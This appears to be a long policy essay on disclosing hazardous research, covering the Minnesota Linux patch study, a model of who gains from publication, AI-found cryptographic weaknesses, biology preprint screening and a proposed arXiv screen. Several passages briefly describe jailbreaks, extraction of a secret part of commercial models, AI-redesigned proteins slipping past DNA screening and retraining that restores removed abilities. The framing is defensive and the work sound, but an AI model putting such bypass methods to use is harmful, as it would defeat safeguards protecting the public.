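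Neither conference makes authors keep a paper private until the vendor has fixed the flaw. Both allow preprints during review, so the timing is up to the authors, as it is with AI preprints. If the authors ask, USENIX will hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens, which could mean almost seven months for a paper accepted in the first round. An author who posts a paper before telling the vendor would breach the IEEE symposium's expectation that researchers avoid needless harm to users, but users might already have been harmed by then.

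### The Minnesota Linux paper

The IEEE symposium created its ethics committee after its referees overlooked a serious problem in a study of Linux, a free operating system. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux's maintainers would notice sabotage. They used anonymous email accounts to submit small corrections, or patches, that contained new bugs. The maintainers rejected all three faulty patches, though not always because of the bugs.

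Four referees recommended the resulting paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The "Hypocrite Commits" Paper* (2021) explains how the paper was accepted despite its ethical problem. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible concern, but nobody followed it up. Because every referee favoured the paper, the committee did not discuss it at its online meeting.

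In November 2020 the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter, and several people soon complained that the study had experimented on the maintainers without their consent. The symposium's chairs told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study had not involved human subjects, and the symposium kept the paper.

The dispute revived in April 2021 over a separate project by the same group, and Linux developers banned the university from contributing, as Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reported. This time the whole programme committee investigated. It found that the researchers had given the ethics board too little detail, and that they could have learned as much from a simulated project with far less risk. It also found that the paper's description of the patches was partly misleading,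 and that its experiments did not support its main claims. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

University of Minnesota researchers wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had meant to make Linux safer and that no faulty patch had entered its code. The Linux Technical Advisory Board reached the same conclusion about the patches. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's department nonetheless apologised for the extra work it had caused. That work included rechecking the university's earlier contributions, and a reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who had done so.

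The case supports open scrutiny in one respect, since outsiders who had seen only an abstract objected to a study that four referees had praised. It offers less guidance on dangerous results, because Wu and Lu did harm through the way they ran their experiment and the symposium's first reforms dealt mainly with research on people. Nine of the 20 researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues mentioned the case when explaining why conferences now take ethics more seriously. Some of them also said that ethics review should prevent harm from publishing results.

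### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a dangerous result can help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, depending on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the conditions that determine which side benefits more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the wider benefits of open science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

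Publishing a method helps attackers less if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another. It also helps only those who can use it, so the attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the method but not to invent it. Releasing code or weights widens that group to include less skilled attackers.

Authors often also argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow. A group that publishes because it expects others to do so contributes to the unilateralist's curse.

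Defenders too may already know of the problem, or may be unable to act on a paper about it. Publication helps them only if an effective fix exists and reaches the people at risk. A simplified version of the model puts these conditions into two formulas:

attackers' gain = (1 − a) × u

defenders' gain = (1 − d) × v × f × s

Here a is the chance that attackers would get the method anyway, and u is the chance that they can use it. For defenders, d is the chance that they would find the method without the paper, and v is the chance that they can act on it. A fix exists with probability f and reaches a share s of the affected systems. The figures below are invented, and only the fix differs between the columns.

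| | Bug in widely used software | Weakness in a model that its developer hosts | Weakness in a model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get it anyway (a) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attackers can use it (u) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Attackers' gain** | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |
| Defenders would find it anyway (d) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Defenders can act on it (v) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
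| A fix exists (f) | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Systems the fix reaches (s) | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| **Defenders' gain** | **55%** | **29%** | **6%** |

A software bug usually sits in a few lines of code, which the vendor can often rewrite within weeks. The rewrite removes the bug completely, and many computers install the update automatically. Publishing the bug after a short delay therefore tends to help defenders.

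A trained model's weakness to a kind of jailbreak prompt is harder to repair than a software bug. No single line of code causes it, so the developer has to retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, and a variant of the prompt may still work. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can at least protect every user at once. Models with open weights are the hardest to fix, since nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.

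The result is sensitive to a, the chance that attackers would get the method anyway. If a is 90%, the attackers' gain falls to 5%, slightly below the defenders' gain even for open weights. People who favour publishing jailbreaks can therefore argue that anyone with a computer and some patience would find them. The argument is weaker for a method that took a skilled team a year to develop.

Other fields have problems that no patch can solve. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing flaws is normal in computer security, but locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles this case because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied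 on people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful and hard to give up.

Software that detects AI output is an imperfect remedy. The developers of Grover found that articles that had passed their detector were harder to identify unless the detector was trained on many new examples. To catch fake voices, a company might also have to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant share of risky AI papers help attackers more than defenders.

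People on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed the language of computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who released a replica, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. A month is reasonable for software bugs because vendors can repair most of them in that time, but no one was about to release a similar fix for convincing fake text.

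### Disclosure when nobody can issue a fix

Suppose our group's model finds 200 security holes in 60 programs. The group can report each hole to the program's maintainers and publish the details after a deadline, as Project Zero does. It can't do the same with the model's training recipe, because there is no vendor to notify and no update would make the recipe stop working. A deadline would also lose its main purpose of making a particular company hurry.

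The group could still give defenders a head start by using the model on their behalf before releasing it. Anthropic offers something like this to maintainers of important open-source projects, scanning their code for free with its strongest models and sending them what it finds. The maintainers benefit from the capability without being given the method. The reports also add to their work, so Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending many of them, and includes a suggested fix where it can.

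AI researchers have followed computer security's disclosure rules most closely where a company could repair the flaw. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract a secret part of a commercial language model. Before publishing, they told the companies they knew to be affected, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. Disclosure worked because the companies hosted the models and could protect them centrally.

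Many AI flaws affect several developers at once, and an outsider may not know whom to tell or whether testing the model was allowed. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases. Testers would file reports in a standard format, developers would promise not to punish those who tested in good faith, and a shared centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. The proposal covers flaws in existing models. It would be much less useful for reporting a method that makes the next model more capable, since developers who received the report might adopt the method.

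### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder case with the weaknesses they found in everyday cryptography. Thousands of organisations rely on the same algorithms, so the companies had no single vendor to tell and went to the US government instead.

For two weeks before any official announcement, people speculated online that an AI model had broken a widely used cryptographic standard, and some falsely named RSA, a common encryption method (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 30 November Anthropic openly published four papers on different algorithms, designed to withstand future quantum computers. One described an improved quantum attack that would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of this kind of cryptography.

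Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use". Readers could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

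*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on 5 December, after a week in which conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

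The first step resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, because the companies told people who could organise a repair. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a fix exists, but it spreads slowly. Organisations have to replace the weak algorithms with the new standards, and the two companies don't plan to finish this in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately but would hardly help most defenders, who can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attacks work. The case for withholding the methods is therefore strong until most organisations have switched.

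However, the companies have not announced a publication date. Project Zero uses a deadline to put pressure on a vendor, but the thousands of organisations that have to replace their cryptography now face no comparable pressure. They also cannot tell which of their systems to replace first. Naming the algorithms would help them set priorities, but it would also show attackers where to look.

Telling a government first also differs from telling a vendor. The NSA protects American networks but also intercepts foreign communications, so it has reasons both to use the weaknesses and to repair them. Britain learned of them through an alliance, and the public record does not show which other governments were told, or when.

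Secrecy can help only for a limited time, because every capable laboratory learned from the announcement alone that AI can find weaknesses of this kind. The two companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to speed up the repair, but it does not settle how soon to publish the methods.

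### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could check the cryptographic results that Anthropic published in July 2026 much more easily than those of December. Anthropic described one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a reduced version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it succeed. The AES result is harder to check because it speeds up an attack that remains impractical. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but human experts still have to confirm that the proven statement is the one that matters.

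Outsiders have only the word of two companies and two governments for the December weaknesses. The companies may gain prestige from an alarming discovery, but the British agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its judgement that the discovery is valid counts as some evidence, even though Whitehouse did not explain how the agency checked it.

A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. If it claims it can forge digital signatures, an outside cryptographer can create a new key pair, send the company only the public key, and choose a message for it to sign. A valid signature on that message would be very hard to explain any other way. This test works only if the attack is feasible to run, so it would not help with a method that makes an infeasible attack slightly faster but still infeasible.

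Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, can cover some of those cases. Such a proof convinces the checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend wants to prove that the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who was bluffing would guess correctly half the time, so the chance of passing k rounds by luck is

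(1/2)^k.

After 20 rounds that is less than one in a million. The colour-blind person is then convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to attack cryptography. The proof let others check the estimate without seeing the design of the attack. AI companies could do the same for a result that they can state as an exact claim about a program, such as how many steps it takes. As with formal proofs, even a flawless proof is worthless if it proves the wrong statement.

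Most AI capability results are not exact claims of that kind. For example, nobody can formally prove that a model is better than other models at finding software holes. Our group could instead let outsiders plant new holes in programs and count how many the model finds, while keeping the weights and the recipe private. This test would settle much of the argument about validity, but it would not reduce the hazard, because rivals would still learn that the result is real and worth pursuing, as they did from GPT-3.

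## What biology's screening of preprints offers AI research

Biologists have argued for longer than AI researchers about results whose risks no vendor can patch. Their two main preprint servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, reject some papers they consider too dangerous to post. arXiv's published criteria don't list danger as a reason for rejection.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals laboratories usually use in place of people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts,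 to read both papers.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were open to this if the government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

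Cutting the methods was easy, but redaction failed because no office existed to decide who counted as a legitimate reader and to send them the full text. The dispute delayed one paper by roughly eight months and the other by roughly ten, but Fouchier had already described the result at a conference in September 2011, so other laboratories knew that it was possible.

The board could deliberate because both papers were at journals and still unpublished. bioRxiv did not open until 2013. A virologist with the same result today could try to post it there before submitting it to a journal, and the server's screeners would then decide whether to accept it.

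### From a list to a judgement

The US government issued its first rules on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute. The rules covered only 15 organisms and toxins, and only at institutions with federal funding (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science*). A 2024 policy extended oversight to pathogens that researchers had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

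That policy has now gone too. The White House approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. It is due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The new policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. It bans seven kinds of work, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). These include reviving extinct pathogens and building "mirror life", microbes made from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Offenders can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to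 five years.

The largest change is in how the rules identify dangerous work. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the old frameworks started from a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one starts from the likely consequences of the research. A list is easy to follow but misses new dangers, which a test of consequences can catch. Under such a test, though, scientists may not know in advance whether they are breaking the rules. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as worrying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

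The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research does very little about AI so far. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not bar funding for biology that uses AI, and that an interagency group will monitor the area, including research done entirely by computer. The policy works mainly through grant conditions, so preprint servers still set their own rules.

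### How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen

bioRxiv (2022) describes two steps. Staff first check that a submission is complete, in scope and a proper research paper, while software looks for plagiarism. A volunteer then reads it. These volunteers are scientists who run their own laboratories, and they answer two questions: is this biological research, and could posting it harm the public? A worried volunteer flags the paper, and staff discuss it with the founders or outside advisers if necessary. The whole process usually takes one to two days. medRxiv (2022) asks the same question about harm, but its volunteers are clinicians and other health professionals, and screening takes two to four days.

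So a hazard check need not be slow: arXiv usually takes about a day without one.

The servers' founders explain in *Pandemic preprints* (The BMJ, 2021) that they had always refused work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They made an exception for the virus that causes COVID-19 because many laboratories needed to know about new variants quickly, but they still screened those papers for dual-use problems. Richard Sever, a co-founder, recalls in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that an editor at *Science* had asked what the rule could mean when the pathogen was already causing a pandemic. Three outside experts, including Lipsitch, agreed to advise on doubtful papers, but Sever writes that "in the end, there were few issues."

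When the servers decline a paper, they tell its authors that the work would be "better after peer review", a phrase staff used so often that they shortened it to BAPR. The founders explained in The BMJ that such a paper could do harm if its conclusions turned out to be wrong. That makes sense for a mistaken paper about vaccine side effects, because referees may find the mistake. It makes much less sense for a paper that correctly explains how to make a virus spread. The servers use the same label for papers that may be wrong and papers that are hazardous even if correct, but peer review reliably helps only with errors.

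In October 2026, openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) extended the policy to purely computational work with biosecurity risks. openRxiv, the non-profit that has run both servers since 2025, wrote that dedicated human experts screen this work along with other potential dual-use research. It uses automated tools, but staff make every decision and authors can appeal. Every author must be a verifiable person with an organisation that openRxiv can contact about misconduct.

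Screeners can also act after a preprint is posted, though they seldom do. A 2024 version of medRxiv's help page mentions papers removed for legal or safety reasons in "extremely rare cases".

### How many papers they decline

About 5% of bioRxiv submissions failed its criteria in 2022, for all reasons combined. *AI Content Is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025) cites newer figures from *Nature* showing that the two servers received roughly 7,000 submissions a month and turned away more than ten a day that seemed formulaic and possibly AI-written. That is over 300 a month, or more than 4% of submissions, not counting papers declined on other grounds. Neither figure separates out dual-use papers, which are probably a small part of the total.

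In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 that had passed bioRxiv's screening. The filter, built from government lists of dangerous organisms and techniques, kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work altered which hosts a pathogen could infect. It gave 232 papers an average of 3 or more on at least one criterion. If those 1,000 papers are typical of the ones the filter kept, this method would flag about 1% of all bioRxiv preprints.

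All of these papers had already passed bioRxiv's screen. Either the screeners are permissive or the model flags too many papers, and the study does not show which, because no experts checked the model's flags on a large scale. One flagged paper was about how bat coronaviruses jump to new species, which health agencies have good reason to want to know. When Sharma and colleagues gave the same papers to a second model, its average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A tool whose flags depend that much on the choice of model can pick out papers for a person to read, but it should not make decisions about them.

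### Taking a declined paper elsewhere

Sever told the biosecurity board that "everything can get published somewhere", according to the slides *Responsible Stewardship of Preprints* (2023). Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv refused it over public health concerns. arXiv accepts papers in quantitative biology, so other papers that bioRxiv refuses could appear there too.

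Smith and Sandbrink argue more broadly that journals had been a point of control, though an unreliable one. In 2014, for example, editors consulted authors and US agencies and removed information from two papers on the gene sequences of a new botulinum toxin. Preprints weaken that control because authors gain little from choosing one server over another, so they have no reason to avoid one that posts papers immediately. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them. Openly shared code, data and laboratory protocols weaken journals' control further.

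Smith and Sandbrink suggest that servers require authors to declare that a paper has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without one. They also propose that when one server flags a paper, the others refuse it until it has passed suitable peer review. There are only a few large servers, so this would need far fewer signatories than an agreement among journals. A forum post proposing a similar project, *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, quotes Sever as saying that arXiv and the biology servers "already communicate regularly".

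If servers honoured each other's refusals, an author refused by bioRxiv could not then post the paper on arXiv. But an author who went straight to arXiv would not be screened, so the agreement works only if every server in it does some screening of its own. A declaration catches only authors who already suspect a problem, though it might prompt others to consider the question for the first time.

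Smith and Sandbrink prefer remedies that act earlier or control access. Researchers could deposit risky code and data in repositories that check who is requesting them, as medical databases do with patient records. Referees would get access during review, and a public entry would let the depositors collect citations. Developers could also let people use a model online without releasing the model itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Some journals review a study's plan before the work begins, and editors could add a biosecurity expert at that stage, when the experiment is still easy to change.

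They admit that people would exploit such exceptions. A researcher with invented data might claim that security prevents sharing it, so someone trustworthy has to check whatever authors withhold. They also concede that access controls can obstruct honest scientists without stopping determined criminals, and that judging applicants by their institution's record would disadvantage researchers at lesser-known institutions.

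### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A study led by Microsoft shows these ideas working. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues began testing whether AI could defeat that check. They used openly available design software to rewrite 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, then tested them against four of the screening tools that DNA companies use. The tools missed many of the variants. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

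Before publishing, the team alerted the developers of the screening tools and the DNA companies, and spent about ten months working with them on improvements. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep working. The team posted a preprint in December 2024 and published the *Science* paper in October 2025. It gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva that sorts the material into tiers by hazard and checks who applicants are and what they want it for. Microsoft gave the non-profit money to keep the service going.

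This was coordinated disclosure applied to biology, and it worked because a small group of companies could install a fix. It also provided a body that could pass the missing details to the right readers, which the bird flu board had lacked in 2012. The preprint did no visible damage to this process because the fix came before it.

The protection is incomplete. The variants likeliest to keep working were identified only by a computer's estimate, and 3% of them still got through. The fix also helps only where companies screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress needs to extend the new American screening rules, which apply only to federally funded science.

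### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted a bioRxiv preprint on designing whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text. They tested roughly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Mixtures of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage the designs were based on, which could matter for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

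The team relied on two main safeguards. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the laboratory work used a well-studied phage and strains of bacteria that do not cause disease. Critics worried less about these phages than about later work. The geneticist Craig Venter told MIT Technology Review that the same work on smallpox or anthrax would cause "grave concerns". The first safeguard is also limited because Evo's weights are open, so others can train the model further. Later in 2025 another group reported that further training on human viruses restored some of the ability the developers had tried to exclude.

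No list of dangerous organisms would have stopped this preprint, because the phage is harmless. If there is a hazard, it is the demonstration that a model can write a working genome, and redacting the methods section would not have hidden that. A bioRxiv screener who asks only whether posting *this* paper could harm the public would reasonably answer no. With many AI capability results, too, the demonstration is harmless and the worry is where else the method would work.

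### What would transfer to arXiv

Screening in biology depends on a fairly clear idea of what to look for, people trained to spot it, and few enough papers for them to handle. arXiv has none of these yet for AI papers.

A list of concern for computer science could cover papers that present any of four things: an attack that still works on a system in use, a way to strip the safeguards from models that people have already downloaded, a tool for designing pathogens or toxins, or an AI agent that breaks into networks, released with its code. Screeners could identify each with a yes-or-no question. Training methods that make models generally more capable, such as the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, would not fit the list. A rule broad enough to include them would cover much of machine learning and require screeners to predict consequences, a kind of judgement that biologists now complain about. So a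 screen modelled on biology's could address misuse, but it would do little to address fears about faster progress in AI itself.

Screeners would be harder to find than a list, because arXiv's moderators, like conference referees, are not required to know anything about crime or weapons. arXiv could start by sending its few papers on designing biological sequences to openRxiv's screeners, who already have the expertise.

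arXiv's volume is about six times that of bioRxiv and medRxiv together, and openRxiv says that its servers have yet to see the deluge that others face. A human reader for every paper, as at bioRxiv, is out of the question.

### A two-stage screen for computer science papers

In the first stage, software would screen every new computer science submission with a keyword filter and two language models that read the full text, and any paper that one of them flagged would go to people. There would be two models because of the disagreement that Sharma and colleagues found. arXiv should run the models on its own computers, because sending dangerous manuscripts to outside companies would itself be a small leak.

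In the second stage, two trained screeners would each spend 20 minutes on a flagged paper and answer the four questions on the list. They would refer one paper in ten to outside specialists, and each referral would take five hours. Suppose arXiv receives 20,000 computer science papers a month, a little under half of its October 2026 total, and a full-time screener reads for 130 hours a month.

| Share of papers flagged by software | Papers for screeners | Screeners' hours | Specialists' hours | Full-time staff needed |
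|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 133 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 600 | 400 | 300 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,333 | 1,000 | 17.9 |

The 1% row uses the rate from the bioRxiv study, where the model saw only abstracts. Computer security papers routinely discuss attacks, so 3% seems a safer guess. At $60 an hour, the workload in the middle row would cost $42,000 a month, or about $2 per submission. Sever puts the cost of a preprint in the tens of dollars and a journal article in the thousands. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, though arXiv would have to recruit people with rare skills.

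The share of dangerous papers the screen would catch is less certain. Suppose one paper in 1,000 needs to be delayed, or 20 a month. If the software flags 80% of them and the screeners recognise 70% of those, arXiv would hold 11 and post nine. If the screeners also wrongly held 5% of the harmless papers sent to them, arXiv would hold another 29. If they recognised only 20% of the flagged dangerous papers, roughly the rate at which one NeurIPS committee repeated another's ethics flags, they would catch three of the 20.

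If arXiv holds an AI paper as hazardous, the hold should have a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days. This would suit the field better than advising the authors to wait for peer review, because AI conference referees seldom stop a paper for its hazards. During the hold, arXiv could put the authors in touch with whoever can fix the flaw the paper exposes, or suggest that they move the code to a repository with controlled access. It could also record the submission date privately and print it when the paper appears, so that the authors would keep their claim to priority and rivals would not learn in the meantime that the result existed.

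Authors could easily avoid the screen by changing their wording or posting on their own website. The screen would mainly help with authors who had not noticed a danger, or who had noticed it but saw no convenient alternative to posting. Authors whose papers are wrongly delayed will complain, and so will people who think arXiv let too much through. Sever recalls that critics called the biology servers irresponsible for posting COVID-19 papers and "wimps" for refusing some.

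arXiv could test most of this without delaying anyone. For six months the software could flag papers while arXiv posted them as usual, and screeners could read the flagged ones afterwards, along with a random sample of the rest. That would replace the invented rates above with measured ones, and show whether two screeners given the same paper and the same four questions usually agree.

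## Capability results that companies announce themselves

Screening at arXiv would cover only papers submitted there. The leading AI companies now announce many of their results in blog posts, in papers on their own websites and in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Companies often use neither a preprint server nor peer review, although people on all sides of the dispute about preprints tend to assume that authors choose between the two.

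### Results without a server or a journal

AI companies announced several mathematical results themselves in 2026. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used social media to post a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomial maps. Other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

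Three weeks later Anthropic announced progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof, Claude wrote a version that a computer could check, and two outside experts read the paper at short notice. On 23 August, Alpöge announced in another post that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled an old question in geometry. The paper ran to nearly 100 pages, and the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was badly written.

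Companies introduce new models in the same way, and they often leave out the method, as OpenAI did with o1. If the hypothetical group with a model for finding software vulnerabilities worked for such a company, it could publish its score in a system card, sell access to the model and keep the training recipe secret. This would protect the recipe better than any conference embargo, but outsiders would have little to check.

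### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Some companies have also limited what their researchers may publish as ordinary papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the article's description of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

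DeepMind's reported aim for the embargo was to protect Google's lead over its competitors, though the delay might also give defenders some time to prepare. A company with that aim will hold back different papers than one that fears misuse. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the withheld work included results that made Google's own models look weak and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, both of which safety researchers would want to see.

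One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Campaigners for a ban on publishing new AI algorithms cite the first of those papers, from 2017, so commercial rivalry may be achieving a small part of their aim.

The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments with the release, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, which describe DeepMind's system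 for predicting the shapes of proteins, had moved to other work within the past year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* links this to an overhaul of Google's research strategy but does not show that DeepMind publishes less.

Most of the evidence about how much the large laboratories publish comes from accounts like these. A yearly count of their papers would help but could mislead, because a company can publish as many papers as before while holding back the few its rivals most want.

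### What each kind of document lets an outsider check

The table shows what readers can typically expect, though individual documents vary a good deal.

| | Preprint | Journal paper | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | As much as the authors choose to describe | Referees can ask for missing details | Mostly left out |
| Training data | Authors decide | Referees can ask, but may get little | General description |
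| Code | Authors decide | Depends on the journal | Rarely included |
| Safety tests | Optional | Included if referees insist | Usually included, but the company chooses them |
| Right to reply | Anyone can post a rival preprint | Readers can send the editors a comment | No formal route |

The DeepSeek-R1 paper included safety tests only in its peer-reviewed version, which still gave little information about the model's training data. Company disclosures can be even less detailed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers, credits OpenAI for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Outsiders can learn from this how OpenAI collects pages, but not which pages it used to train a particular model.

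The company also decides when to publish. Fortune noted that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model to customers.

The lack of a formal right to reply mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reported that Spanish mathematicians said the method was theirs, and that OpenAI corrected its announcement to acknowledge their contribution. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, published his own statement. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster did not know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of their approach so quickly, and asked whether its model had seen his private prompts to OpenAI's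 coding tool. By Buckmaster's account, an OpenAI researcher told him that it had not, but would not say whether OpenAI had trained the model on user data. An editor could have asked OpenAI to document how it reached the result, but readers of a company announcement have to rely on whatever the company agrees to say.

### One model, two scores

Outsiders check some company claims without peer review. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize tests companies' models itself on hidden material. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize uses hidden sets for its earlier puzzles to reduce the risk that developers have tuned a model to the questions or that the answers were in its training data.

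In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

The difference comes from the software around the model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because the standard score is better for comparing models, while the adapted score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's software would get.

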